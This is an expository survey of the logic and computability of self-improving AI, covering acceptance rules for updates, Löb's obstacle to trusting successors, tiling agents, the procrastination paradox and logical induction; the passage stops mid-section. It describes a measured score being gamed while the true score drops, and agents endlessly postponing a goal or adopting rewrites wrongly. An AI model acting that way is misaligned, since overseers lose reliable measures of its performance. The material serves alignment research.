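Suppose an automatic acceptance rule could list every improvement and only improvements. For any program *r*, let *p* run *r* and then output 1, and let *q* output 1 immediately. Then *q* is an improvement on *p* exactly when *r* never halts. If we ran *r* while going through the list, eventually either *r* would halt or the pair (*p*, *q*) would appear, and we would know whether *r* halts. No program can decide this for every *r*, so a rule that accepts only improvements must miss at least one. If it missed only finitely many, we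 could add them to its list and make the list complete, so it must miss infinitely many.

In this example, running *q* is an easy way to prove that it succeeds, but there may be no proof that *p* never will. Someone could show that a new coding agent fixes a bug in a minute, yet be unable to prove that the old agent, which has been working on it for a month, will never finish. In practice, people would set a time limit instead of insisting on such a proof.

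### What a time limit restores

Let *J*_*T*(*p*) be 1 if *p* outputs 1 within *T* steps, and 0 otherwise. This is a measured score that a program can always compute. Suppose the improver has *T*_*E* steps to write each proposal, and the rule considers at most *B* proposals. The rule can then check them all:

1. Run the incumbent for up to *T* steps to find its measured score.
2. Have the improver write the next proposal, and skip it if this takes more than *T*_*E* steps.
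3. Run the proposal for up to *T* steps, and return it if its measured score is higher than the incumbent's.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until *B* proposals have had their turn, then report that there is no improvement.

The procedure returns a version only if it improves the measured score, and it finds such a version if the improver writes one in time. If *T* and *T*_*E* are both a million and *B* is 100, running the programs takes at most 201 million steps. The rule can calculate new limits for each incumbent and improver, as long as it sets them before testing starts.

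The self-referential candidate *q* now runs out of time. To judge *q*, the rule runs it for up to *T* steps, so the whole procedure takes more than *T* steps. But *q* starts by running the rule, so it reaches its own time limit before it gets the decision. Its measured score is 0, and the rule rejects it. A cleverer *q* cannot predict the decision in time and do the opposite, because the rule would base its decision on the result of running *q*.

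Rejecting *q* is correct by its measured score but wrong by its true score. With more time, *q* would detect the rejection and output 1, so it is a true improvement that the rule has missed, as the theorem implies.

Moser and colleagues extend the procedure to agents that interact with an environment. They assume a fixed number of steps, finitely many actions and observations, a limit on the agent's computing time at each step, and computable probabilities and rewards that are all rational numbers. A program can then calculate the expected reward exactly by working through every possible history. This may take too long, since 10 possible observations at each of 20 steps allow up to 10^20 histories. If the probabilities or rewards are not rational, a program may only be able to approximate the expected reward, and it may never determine whether two versions have exactly the same expected reward.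 The rule could then accept a candidate only when the approximation shows that its expected reward is higher by a certain margin.

### Five accepted updates that halve the true score

Exhaustive checking also accepts every update in the ten-task example, in which the true score falls as the measured score rises. To construct the example, number the tasks from 0 to 9 and the versions from 0 to 5. Version *i* does the following:

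- It solves the first *i* tasks immediately.
- It fails the last *i* tasks.
- On the tasks in between, it waits for *T* + 1 steps and then gives the correct answer.

| Version | Solved in time (measured score) | Solved too late | Failed | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

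None of these programs refers to itself or to the rule. A single update could do more damage than all five together. If it made the agent fast on one task but caused it to fail the other nine, the agent's measured score would rise from 0 to 1 while its true score fell from 10 to 1.

Moser and colleagues recommend a short time limit for routine checks and an occasional check with a longer limit. The longer check would expose the loss in this example, but the construction works for any limit, so an agent that waited even longer would pass that check too. They leave open how fast the true score could fall if the improver adapted to the schedule of longer checks.

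### What self-modification cannot add

A system might try to solve these problems itself by devising better tests or rewriting its acceptance rule. Chien-Ping Lu proves limits on both in *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (May 2026).

Suppose two versions always halt and answer every question with yes or no. For any such pair, there is a finite set of tests that guarantees that if the versions agree on all the tests, they agree on every question. If the versions differ on some question, that question alone is enough, and if they never differ, the set can be empty. However, no program can produce a suitable set for every pair of versions.

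To see why, suppose one version always answers no, and the other takes a number *t* and answers yes if some program *r* halts within *t* steps and no otherwise. The two versions differ only if *r* eventually halts. Running them on the tests would reveal whether *r* ever halts, so a program that could always produce the tests would solve the halting problem. The difficulty therefore remains even when every candidate is certain to finish.

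Lu's result about self-modification concerns the yes-or-no questions that a system could answer with unlimited time and memory. The system can consult a fixed resource *A*, such as a database or a teacher that answers questions, and can rewrite its problem-solving code, acceptance rule and improver any number of times. If a program with access to *A* can carry out each step of this process, then one fixed program with access to *A* can simulate the entire process and give the same answers. Whatever the system can decide after rewriting itself was therefore already computable from *A* at the start. In particular, it cannot rewrite its acceptance rule into one that is sound and complete for all programs that use *A*.

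A fixed set of training data does not change this, because a programmer could write the data into the original program. But a new resource may change it. If an agent passes questions to a source whose answers are not computable from *A*, it can answer questions it could not answer before, without any change to its code.

The result is compatible with almost any practical gain. A question counts as computable even if answering it would take longer than the age of the universe, so a system can become far faster without answering any question that was not already computable. It can also make fewer errors in a given time, learn from fewer examples and reuse earlier work. Lu gives the example of an agent that stores its answers in a growing table, which keeps expanding the range of questions it can answer quickly, although a slower program could have answered all of them. These are the gains most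 people hope for from self-improvement, so we can infer little from the theorem about how far self-improvement could go in practice.

Lu also ran a small experiment in which an agent identifies a hidden rule by asking a teacher 12 yes-or-no questions. Each reply can let the agent work out the answers to a larger share of future inputs, and well-chosen, well-ordered questions raise this share sooner. In each round, the agent tried 64 changes to its list of questions and kept those that did better on a sample of inputs. After the input frequencies shifted, the average share during questioning was 50% with these revisions and 9% with the original list. A simple method that chose the best list for the current sample reached 53% and examined sample inputs 768 times per round, compared with 49,920 for the revising agent. Before the shift, the agent had accepted changes that raised its score on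 the sample but left the true share unchanged.

### Whether the worst case matters for ordinary candidates

One objection to these theorems is that they concern the worst case. An improver is unlikely to write *q* by accident, and if difficult candidates are rare, a rule could be right nearly all the time. Moser and colleagues agree that their results do not rule out useful rules for restricted settings.

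Whether difficult programs are rare depends on how one counts them. *The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one* (Hamkins and Miasnikov, 2013) gives a fast algorithm that solves the halting problem for almost all programs on a common type of Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer. The proportion it solves approaches 100% as the programs get larger. The reason is trivial. The machine moves along a tape and stops working if it runs off the left end, which a random program almost always makes it do before anything interesting happens. The proof does not work for a tape that is endless in both directions, and Hamkins and Miasnikov call this dependence on the model unsatisfactory.

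The opposite result holds for programming languages in which the shortest program for any output is at most a fixed number of bits longer than in any other language. *Generic algorithms for halting problem and optimal machines revisited* (Bienvenu, Desfontaines and Shen, 2015) calls these languages optimal machines. For such a language, every algorithm for the halting problem, even one that uses randomness, gives a wrong answer or none for a share of programs that does not shrink to zero as the programs get longer. The theorem does not give the size of this share, which depends on the algorithm and could be very small.

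Neither result is conclusive, because improvers do not choose programs at random. A language model mostly proposes small edits to working code, and a time limit removes candidates that never finish. The objection is therefore fairly convincing about *q*, but less so about long runs. The drift example needs only updates that trade slow successes for fast ones, which a test with a time limit rewards. And if the improver learns from the rule's decisions, it may propose more and more of the changes that the rule wrongly accepts, so the rule may make more mistakes on later candidates than on early ones.

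An acceptance rule has trouble when good and bad changes look alike, even without self-reference or an improver that adapts. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* considers rules that classify changes as safe or unsafe by their measured features. Suppose the features of safe and unsafe changes follow two bell curves one standard deviation apart, and the rule's false acceptance rates over a million steps may add up to no more than 1. Even if all million proposals were safe, the best possible classifier would accept only about 87 on average. A rule that accepted only changes it could prove safe, and could prove half of the safe ones, would accept about 500,000 and would never accept an unsafe change.

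## Why a system cannot simply trust a successor that reasons as it does

A system that builds a more capable successor cannot predict everything the successor will do. If a chess program could predict every move of a stronger program, it could play those moves itself and would be just as strong. The system therefore has to approve the way the successor decides without knowing the decisions. Fallenstein and Soares call this kind of reasoning Vingean reflection, after Vernor Vinge, a novelist and computer scientist who argued that people cannot foresee what minds greater than their own will do.

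Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, found that a system that acts on proofs has difficulty approving even the successor that should be easiest to approve, one that decides exactly as it does but with a faster or better search. They studied "tiling" agents, which approve the construction of agents very similar to themselves, including their goals, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. The most straightforward way of formalizing such agents leads to a logical difficulty called the Löbian obstacle.

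### What the first system would have to prove

Suppose that a coding agent, A, runs a command only if a formal theory *T* proves that the command is safe, meaning that it destroys none of the user's data. A wants to replace itself with B, which follows the same rule but is better at finding proofs. Installing B is also an action, so A needs a proof in *T* that installing B is safe. It could try to argue as follows:

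1. B's code allows it to run a command only if *T* proves that the command is safe.
2. Whatever *T* proves to be safe is safe.
3. Therefore, every command that B runs will be safe.

A can prove the first step by reading B's code. The second step is true if *T* is sound, and *T* can express it using Gödel's translation of statements about proofs into statements about numbers. But A needs a proof of the second step in *T*.

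*Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness* (Weaver, 2013) describes a simpler case with the same gap. A machine builds an assistant that proves theorems in the machine's own theory. The assistant reports that it has proved a sentence permitting the machine to act. The machine knows that the assistant reasons correctly, but it can conclude only that the sentence is provable, and its rule for acting requires the sentence itself. It therefore has to get the proof and check every line, although it already knows the check will succeed. If the proof is too long to check, the machine can never act on it.

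With a successor, there is nothing to fetch, because B has not yet found the proofs on which it will act.

### Löb's theorem and its proof

The logician Leon Henkin asked what can be said about a sentence that asserts its own provability. Martin Löb's answer, published in 1955, includes the theorem that causes A's difficulty. It applies to any theory *T* that contains Peano arithmetic and has axioms that a program can list. If □φ stands for "*T* proves φ", the theorem is:

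If *T* proves □φ → φ, then *T* proves φ.

The proof uses three facts about provability:

- If *T* proves a statement X, then *T* also proves □X, because it can check the proof of X.
- *T* proves that its theorems can be combined: if □(X → Y) and □X, then □Y.
- *T* proves the first fact about itself: if □X, then □□X.

It also needs a sentence ψ that is equivalent to "if *T* proves ψ, then φ", or □ψ → φ. Gödel's methods provide such a sentence, much as the recursion theorem provides a program that contains its own source code. Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, gives the derivation line by line. In outline, it runs:

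1. Assume that *T* proves □φ → φ.
2. Reasoning in *T*, suppose □ψ. Since ψ is equivalent to □ψ → φ, it follows that □(□ψ → φ).
3. The third fact gives □□ψ. Combining this with step 2 gives □φ.
4. So *T* proves □ψ → □φ. With the assumption in step 1, it also proves □ψ → φ.
5. But □ψ → φ is equivalent to ψ, so *T* proves ψ.
6. By the first fact, *T* proves □ψ.
7. From steps 4 and 6, *T* proves φ.

The argument works for any φ, true or false.

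### The obstacle

To approve B, A needs *T* to prove "if *T* proves that command *c* is safe, then *c* is safe" for every command *c*. By Löb's theorem, *T* would then prove that every command is safe, including one that erases the user's disk. If *T* also proved that erasing the disk is unsafe, it would be inconsistent. So a consistent theory that proves even one command unsafe cannot prove the second step of A's argument.

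The same happens if *T* proves □φ → φ for every statement φ, since φ could be 0 = 1. Gödel's result that a consistent theory cannot prove its own consistency is the case where φ is 0 = 1.

*T* can still prove □φ → φ when it proves φ, but this helps A little, because A can then rely on B's judgement only about commands that A's own theory already shows individually to be safe. A may also be able to avoid the second step. If B's code contains no way to delete or overwrite a file, A can prove B safe without assuming anything about B's proofs. This becomes harder as B's abilities grow, because A must find a property of B's behaviour that holds whatever B decides.

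### A looser rule for acting

A's rule may be too strict. A could instead run a command if *T* proves either that the command is safe or that a proof of its safety exists. Weaver shows that a change like this solves the assistant's case, because the machine can then act on the report alone.

A system A and its proposed successor B both reason in a theory *T*, and B's future commands are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. A can prove that, for every *n*, *T* proves command *n* safe. To install B, A needs a proof that all the commands are safe, or at least a proof that *T* proves this, but neither follows from what A can prove.

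Weaver gives an example of why no consistent theory of this kind can always infer "every case is true" from "every case is provable". With all possible proofs in *T* numbered, *T* can show that, for every *g*, the statement "proof number *g* does not end in 0 = 1" is provable. If proof *g* does not end in 0 = 1, a finite check proves the statement. If it does, *T* is inconsistent and proves everything, including the statement. If *T* could then conclude that no proof ends in 0 = 1, it would prove its own consistency, which no consistent theory of this kind can do.

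The looser rule has another gap. *T* might prove "either *c* is safe, or *T* proves that *c* is safe" without proving either half. Either half alone would permit the command, but A still isn't allowed to run it.

### Approving a successor with a weaker theory

Löb's theorem limits what a theory can prove about its own proofs, but a stronger theory can prove that a weaker one is reliable. Let *T*₀ be Peano arithmetic with some true axioms about computers and files. *T*₁ adds the assumption that whatever *T*₀ proves is true, *T*₂ adds the same assumption about *T*₁, and so on up to *T*₅. (Each assumption is really a list of axioms, one for each form of statement, because no single sentence can define truth for the whole language.)

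A system that uses *T*₅ can approve a successor that uses *T*₄. The argument about B now works, because *T*₅ proves that whatever *T*₄ proves to be safe is safe. That successor can approve one that uses *T*₃, and so on down to *T*₀. After five rewrites, the system uses *T*₀ and cannot approve another successor in this way.

Each successor can prove less than the one before. For example, *T*₅ proves that *T*₄ is consistent, but *T*₄ does not. The loss may not affect everyday work, since *T*₀ is enough for most ordinary reasoning about programs. But the system loses the ability to approve further successors.

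A system that starts with *T*₁,₀₀₀,₀₀₀ can be rewritten a million times. Combining all the numbered theories into one would let the first system choose any of them for its successor, so it would not have to fix the number of rewrites at the start. But once it chooses, the number of remaining rewrites is finite.

Self-improvement would ideally go the other way, towards successors that can prove more. *T*₄ cannot prove that *T*₅ is sound, because *T*₅ includes everything in *T*₄, so such a proof would also establish *T*₄'s own soundness. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes this obstacle as making it impossible to consistently trust reasoning systems more powerful than one's own.

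### Which rewrites of the Gödel machine need this trust

The Gödel machine has a somewhat easier task than A because it does not have to prove that every later action is safe. Its target theorem is only that switching to a rewrite has higher utility than continuing with the current software, and the machine will act on its theory's proofs in either case. If both options lead to the same later rewrites at the same times, the machine can compare them without proving that those rewrites are good.

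| Rewrite | Does the machine need to trust new proofs? |
|---|---|
| A better way of choosing actions, with the proof searcher unchanged | No, if the later rewrites stay the same |
| A faster subroutine with provably identical output | No, if the saved time goes to earning rewards |
| A proved theorem added to the axioms as a shortcut | Not for soundness, since the new axioms prove exactly the same statements |
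| One simple action forever, with the proof searcher deleted | No, because no later proofs guide the machine |
| A new searcher that will find different rewrites | Usually yes |
| A new *check()* that accepts proofs in a stronger theory | Yes, if the case for it rests on those proofs being right |

The machine can prove that the faster subroutine is an improvement if the saved time goes to the part of the software that earns rewards, because the proof can then ignore the value of future rewrites. If the machine instead uses the time to search for rewrites, it will find the same ones sooner, which is an advantage only if they are good. All the machine can establish about them in advance is that its theory will have proved them good, and Löb's theorem blocks the step from there to concluding that they are good.

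The same difficulty arises more directly with a new searcher. The machine may be able to prove that the new searcher will find more target theorems than the old one, but this does not establish that finding more of them leads to more reward.

A limit on proof length makes the difference less absolute. For any fixed limit, such as 1,000 symbols, *T* can prove "if φ has a proof within the limit, then φ". One way is to check every string up to that length, which either finds a proof of φ or shows that there is none. But with an alphabet of 50 symbols, there are about 10^1699 strings of 1,000 symbols. A practical machine would need a shorter argument, and its successor could act only on proofs within the limit.

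A system can also avoid the obstacle by keeping its acceptance rule fixed. If a fixed program checks a proof for every change, the system can replace its improver any number of times without proving that all future proofs will be right. The designers assume the theory is sound, so the system does not have to prove it.

### An artefact of proof or a problem of self-trust

People trust reasoning that they cannot prove sound. Most mathematicians believe that whatever Peano arithmetic proves is true, but not because they proved it within Peano arithmetic. Coding agents that accept changes after a test do not need a proof of soundness either. These cases suggest that the obstacle arises only from requiring proof before every action.

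Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning, according to *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025). Part of the reason is clear if we read "*T* proves X" as "the agent gives X a probability of at least 90%". Löb's proof repeatedly combines X → Y with X to obtain Y. If X → Y and X each have a probability of 90%, Y may have a probability of only 80%, which is below the threshold, so the proof fails.

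Replacing proof with belief does not by itself remove the obstacle. Ahrenbach argues that the standard logics of knowledge and belief also face it, drawing on the logician Raymond Smullyan's parallel between theories that prove statements and reasoners who believe them. The proof of Löb's theorem works for any reasoner who can consider self-referential sentences, believes whatever follows from its beliefs, believes every theorem of its logic, and believes that it holds each of its beliefs. The most common logic of knowledge, S5, meets these conditions once it allows self-reference. Because S5 also has the axiom that whatever an agent knows is true, an agent that follows it would know every statement, true or false. The most common logic of belief leads to belief in a contradiction.

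Ahrenbach concludes that these logics cannot describe human-like agents. This may reflect the limits of the logics more than the nature of the agents, since people don't believe everything that follows from their beliefs and are uncertain about many of the things they believe. But the result shows that the obstacle can affect systems that never write a formal proof.

A proof-based agent can also make a bad choice because of Löb's theorem when it has no successor. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that can take either $5 or $10. It searches for a proof of the form "if I take the 5, I get *x*, and if I take the 10, I get *y*", and takes the $5 if *x* is greater than *y*. Otherwise it takes the $10. Suppose it proved the sentence "if I take the 5, I get 5, and if I take the 10, I get 0". It would then take the $5. The second half of the sentence would be true because the agent does not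 take the $10, and in ordinary logic an if-then statement with a false condition is true. The agent can prove that a proof of the sentence would make the sentence true, so by Löb's theorem it can prove the sentence itself. Given enough time to search, it finds that proof and takes the $5.

If an agent needs grounds for trusting a successor, it seems to need them for trusting its later self as well, because an agent that keeps running relies on its future decisions whether or not it rewrites any code. The case for this wider problem of self-trust doesn't depend on Löb's theorem. *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem*, an essay on MIRI's work, asks why an agent that cannot believe "anything that I believe is true" should even think its own continued existence is valuable.

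Demski and colleagues tested how much of the problem disappears without Löb's theorem. They studied agents that follow updateless decision theory, which recommends the action one would have wanted to commit to before learning which situation one is in. In one version, the agent starts by choosing a complete policy, which specifies a response to every possible observation. They proved that this agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, provided its utility depends only on its outward behaviour. If rewriting itself would lead to better behaviour, it could have chosen that behaviour directly. They found this unsatisfying, because one large computation settles everything in advance and the agent never has to trust a decision it cannot predict.

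Another version chooses one action at a time and may have good reason not to trust itself. Demski and colleagues give an example in which the agent twice chooses between a red and a green button, with its memory of the first choice erased in between. It gets $10 for choosing green both times, $5 for choosing red both times and nothing otherwise. Suppose it thinks there is an 80% chance that it chooses red the other time. Red is then worth $4 on average and green only $2, so it chooses red, although it would earn more by rewriting itself to always choose green.

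Demski and colleagues had to assume that this version never faces such coordination problems in order to prove that it has no reason to modify itself. They call this a "bold and unjustifiable assumption" that the agent believes its own decisions are good. So the contradiction from Löb's theorem seems to come from all-or-nothing belief, but removing that kind of belief leaves the agent without a reason to trust its later decisions. Their theorems also concern an agent that does not want to change how it decides, whereas an improvement operator has to approve a successor that decides better.

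## Proposed ways to justify trust in a successor

If each agent can only approve successors with weaker theories than its own, the line of successors eventually runs out of theories. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff looked for ways to continue the line forever with proof power that never falls below a fixed level. They found two constructions, parametric polymorphism and an infinite descending sequence of theories.

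### A level that the agent never learns

With parametric polymorphism, a system reasons as if it were at some level κ (the Greek letter kappa) of the numbered chain of theories, without knowing the value of κ. The name comes from programming, where a function is parametrically polymorphic if the same code works for any type of data. In outline:

1. Agent A reasons with a theory that mentions κ, but no axiom gives its value.
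2. A considers a successor, B, with the same code and the same rule for acting. From A's point of view, B is at level κ − 1.
3. A trusts proofs from the level below its own, so it can prove that whatever B proves to be safe is safe.
4. B calls its own level κ too, so it can approve the next agent by the same argument.

A late agent in the line never notices that the levels have run out. According to a comment on *Tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism*, an agent of this kind never discovers anything about κ, so it can always approve another like itself.

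If the line of rewrites is endless, κ cannot be an ordinary number, because each rewrite lowers the level by one and a whole number cannot go down forever without passing zero. The assumptions are still consistent, because any single proof has finite length and would be correct for a large enough ordinary κ. For example, a proof about 100 rewrites would be correct if κ were 100. All the assumptions are true together only in what logicians call a "nonstandard" interpretation, which includes extra numbers larger than all of 0, 1, 2 and so on, and κ has to be one of those extra numbers.

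### A sequence of theories with no end

In the other construction, each theory approves the next one and there is no last theory. Call the theories *U*₁, *U*₂, *U*₃ and so on. One way to define them uses ZF, a standard set of axioms for set theory. Number all possible proofs in ZF, and let *U*ₙ be Peano arithmetic with this assumption added:

If none of the first *n* proofs in ZF ends in a contradiction, then whatever *U*ₙ₊₁ proves is true.

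For any particular *n*, a program can check the first *n* proofs. *U*ₙ can therefore prove that they contain no contradiction, and it follows that *U*ₙ₊₁ is reliable. An agent using *U*₁ can approve a successor that uses *U*₂, and so on without end. Every theory in the sequence includes all of Peano arithmetic.

If ZF is consistent, so are all these theories. Roughly, if the millionth proof in ZF ended in a contradiction, the added assumption would have no effect from *U*₁,₀₀₀,₀₀₀ onwards, and the sequence would be an ordinary chain of finite length. Peano arithmetic cannot rule out that such a proof exists, so it cannot refute the sequence.

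However, each of these theories proves that such a proof does exist, which is false if ZF is consistent. A false belief of this kind could make a Gödel machine with an unlimited lifetime search forever for a contradiction that doesn't exist. Other definitions do not avoid the problem. In a write-up from a December 2013 MIRI workshop, Yudkowsky reports a theorem by Herreshoff, Benja Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong. It states that if each theory in an endless sequence of extensions of Peano arithmetic proves that the next one is sound, then all of them have only nonstandard interpretations, so none is true of the ordinary whole numbers.

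Weaver accepts that both constructions give each agent a provable justification for activating the next. He calls them clever but says "they have a nonstandard flavor". He thinks this is probably unavoidable unless someone changes the problem.

### Letting the successor think but not act

Weaver's alternative starts with a weaker notion than truth. A statement is "assertible" if there is a perfect rational justification for asserting it. His axioms include the following:

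- If a statement is true, it is assertible.
- If "A implies B" and A are both assertible, B is assertible.
- If every case of a general statement is assertible, the general statement is assertible.

He leaves out the axiom that whatever is assertible is true, because it would bring back the contradiction. He also gives up the rule that every statement about assertibility is either true or false. A theory with these axioms can prove that all its theorems are assertible, and even that its own consistency is assertible.

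Weaver then changes the rule for acting so that, whenever a proof that a command is safe would allow the agent to run it, a proof that its safety is assertible is enough too. This resolves the two cases that the looser rule about provability could not handle. If an agent can prove that each command in an endless list is provably safe, then the safety of the whole list is assertible. If it can prove "either *c* is safe, or *T* proves that *c* is safe", then the safety of *c* is assertible in both cases.

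The new rule is only as trustworthy as the original theory. Weaver shows that if that theory is Peano arithmetic plus the false axiom that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent, the extended version proves that 0 = 1 is assertible. Every statement is then assertible, so the rule would permit every command.

An agent that uses this rule can trust another agent's proofs, but it still cannot give that agent general permission to act. Weaver's simplest answer is to withhold that permission by having the coding agent keep the code that runs commands and rewrite only the code that searches for proofs. The new searcher would report that a command is provably safe, and the old code would run it without checking the proof line by line. The searcher could improve any number of times, but the code that runs commands would never improve. If that code is slow or misses good opportunities, a better searcher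 will not help much.

Weaver also describes an endless line of agents, M₁, M₂, M₃ and so on, that do act and all use the same theory. M₁ may act if it can prove that its action makes the goal assertible to depth κ₁, where depth 2 means "it is assertible that the goal is assertible". M₁ knows that M₂ will act only after proving that the goal is assertible to depth κ₂, and an axiom sets κ₁ = κ₂ + 1. Whatever M₂ proves is assertible, which adds one level, so M₁ can prove that activating M₂ makes the goal assertible to depth κ₁. As with parametric polymorphism, no ordinary numbers satisfy κ₁ = κ₂ + 1, κ₂ = κ₃ + 1 and so on forever.

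M₁ must also establish that M₂ will do something, but activating M₃ counts. The rules therefore allow M₁ to activate M₂, M₂ to activate M₃ and so on, without any of them achieving the goal.

### The procrastination paradox

This failure does not depend on Weaver's axioms. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) illustrates it with an agent that wants someone to press a button and does not care when. At each step the agent can press the button or wait. If it waits, it faces the same choice at the next step with the same code.

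The agent's default is to press the button. It has a component that searches for alternatives, and it accepts one only with a proof that its expected utility is at least as high as that of the default. The component proposes waiting and argues as follows:

1. If I wait, my next version will either press the button or wait.
2. It will wait only if it has a proof that the button still gets pressed eventually.
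3. Whatever my next version proves is true.
4. Either way, the button gets pressed, so waiting is as good as pressing it now.

The agent waits. Every later version follows the same argument and waits too, so no version ever presses the button.

The mistake is in the third step, where the agent assumes that its successor's proofs are right even though they rest on the same assumption about the next successor. Formally, a theory that makes this assumption about itself is inconsistent by Löb's theorem. Fallenstein and Soares present the informal version because it requires only that the agent sufficiently trust its successor's reasoning, whether or not that reasoning consists of formal proofs.

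An agent that uses ordinary set theory cannot take the third step, so it fails to prove that waiting is acceptable and presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares conclude that the Löbian obstacle is how ordinary set theory avoids the paradox, and that a good solution to the obstacle must not bring the paradox back.

A deadline would also help. If someone had to press the button by step 10, the version at step 10 would have no successor to rely on. But many goals of a self-improving system have no natural deadline. A coding agent might postpone a difficult repair because it expects a better version of itself to do it later, and each better version would have the same reason to postpone it.

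### Trusting only claims that a finite check could refute

Fallenstein found an endless sequence of sound theories by limiting what each theory assumes about the next. Each theory trusts its successor only about statements of the form "for every time *t*, this checkable condition holds up to *t*". One such condition is "up to time *t*, the agent has destroyed none of the user's data". If such a statement is false, the condition fails at some definite time, and a finite check would show it.

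The claim "someone will eventually press the button" does not have this form, because however long we watch without seeing it happen, someone might still press the button later. The agent therefore cannot use its successor's proof of this claim, and the argument for waiting fails. An agent can approve successors forever if it only needs to know that nothing goes wrong, but it gets no similar assurance that they will eventually accomplish anything.

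Fallenstein and Soares recover part of this by discounting future rewards. Suppose the reward at each step is between 0 and 1, and the steps have weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. After 10 steps, the remaining rewards are worth at most 1/1,024 in total. If a rewrite were worse than the default, calculating far enough ahead would reveal it, because the remaining rewards would be too small to make up the difference. The statement "This rewrite earns at least as much as the default" therefore has the permitted form, as long as the weights and expected rewards are fractions that a program can compute. They sketch how an agent could use this to justify an unlimited series of rewrites.

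The method does not carry over directly to the Gödel machine, which has to prove that a rewrite is strictly better than continuing its own search. The machine cannot prove that its theory is consistent, so it cannot rule out that an inconsistency would lead the continued search to approve an arbitrary rewrite that happens to be the best possible one. Fallenstein and Soares conclude that the machine cannot prove any action strictly better than its default. That seems too broad, because the later search does not affect the comparison when both options lead to the same later rewrites, as with the faster subroutine.

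### Probabilities that describe themselves

Christiano, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2013), in *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic*, tried to avoid the obstacle by replacing proof with probability. They showed that a consistent assignment of probabilities, *P*, can cover statements about *P* itself. For every statement φ and all fractions *a* and *b*, it satisfies this condition:

If *a* < *P*(φ) < *b*, then *P*("*a* < *P*(φ) < *b*") = 1.

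If the system assigns rain a probability of 70%, it is certain that this probability is between 69.9% and 70.1%, or within any narrower range around 70%, but it may be unsure whether the probability is exactly 70%.

The system needs this tiny margin because of statements like G, "the probability of G is less than 50%". If *P*(G) were 40%, the system would be certain that *P*(G) is less than 50%. This is G itself, so *P*(G) would have to be 100%. If *P*(G) were 60%, the system would be certain that G is false, so *P*(G) would have to be 0%. That leaves exactly 50%, with the system unsure whether *P*(G) is 50% or very slightly less.

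This is much more than a consistent theory can know about the truth of its own theorems. But according to Fallenstein and Soares, the system runs into the procrastination paradox in almost the same form as proof-based systems do. Demski and colleagues add that the system is not computationally feasible, so an agent could not use it directly.

### Trusting one's future beliefs

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) described an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before it can prove or refute them. It treats each probability as the market price of a contract that pays $1 if the statement turns out to be true, so a price of 70 cents means a probability of 70%. The algorithm sets its prices so that no trader with a reasonably fast strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount of money.

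Let *P*ₙ be the algorithm's probabilities on day *n*, and *E*ₙ its expected values on that day. Let *f*(*n*) be some later day, φₙ a statement and *p*ₙ a probability. The self-trust theorem is:

*E*ₙ[ 1(φₙ) × Ind(*P*_*f*(*n*)(φₙ) > *p*ₙ) ] ≳ *p*ₙ × *E*ₙ[ Ind(*P*_*f*(*n*)(φₙ) > *p*ₙ) ]

Here 1(φₙ) is 1 if φₙ is true and 0 if it is false. Ind is 1 if the later probability exceeds *p*ₙ by more than a small margin, is 0 if it does not exceed *p*ₙ, and changes smoothly in between, which avoids the problem G causes at an exact threshold. The sign ≳ means the left side is at least as large as the right side, apart from an error that shrinks to zero as *n* grows.

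If the algorithm learned today that it would later give a statement a probability above 90%, it would already give the statement a probability of about 90% or more. For example, if it assigns a 30% probability to its later probability for a statement exceeding 90%, it must assign at least about 27% to this happening and the statement being true.

The result has several gaps when applied to an improvement operator. It holds in the limit but doesn't give a day after which the error is small. According to a comment on *Working through a small tiling result*, the algorithm's beliefs can still be distorted, and only the total distortion over an endless run is guaranteed to be finite. A single error could still lead the system to adopt a disastrous rewrite.

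The theorem also applies only to the same algorithm run for longer, so it does not cover a rewrite that replaces the algorithm with a different one.

Even a later version with excellent beliefs might do the wrong thing. The coding agent could be right to trust its successor's predictions of which files a command will delete, but the successor might still delete the user's files. Demski and colleagues note that logical induction does not provide what their decision theory needs, because the theory evaluates actions by the agent's earliest beliefs, and a logical inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything.

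### Weakening the logic of belief

Another approach is to drop one of the conditions that make Löb's theorem apply to belief, such as the assumption that an agent that believes something also believes that it believes it. Ahrenbach examines the effects of changing these conditions or the axiom that whatever an agent knows is true.

Some changes to an agent's logic are not enough to avoid the problems caused by Löb's theorem. Jaakko Hintikka's logic of knowledge drops the assumption that agents know when they do not know something, but keeps the assumption that they know when they do, and Löb's theorem still leads to a contradiction. In a logic by Kraus and Lehmann, agents believe that all their beliefs are true, so by Löb's theorem they believe everything. This failure is closer to the successor problem.

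Banning self-referential sentences would work, but Ahrenbach considers this too restrictive for human-like agents. The ban would also rule out common knowledge, which is self-referential because each person has to know that everyone has it. Giving up the axiom that knowledge is true would let an agent "know" falsehoods, and he leaves defending that idea to future work.

Ahrenbach instead proposes two "Löb-safe" logics that combine knowledge and belief, which he calls Reasonable and Supported. These logics avoid the contradiction, so an agent can reason about its own beliefs without coming to believe everything. To approve a rewrite, the agent would still need assumptions that connect its successor's beliefs to the results of its actions.

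### Recent tiling results

*Working through a small tiling result*, a post James Payor published in May 2025, changes what an agent has to prove. In the example, a program can receive two kinds of question. It may be asked whether it wants chocolate, and it should always say yes. Or it may be shown another program's code and asked whether to accept that program as its successor.

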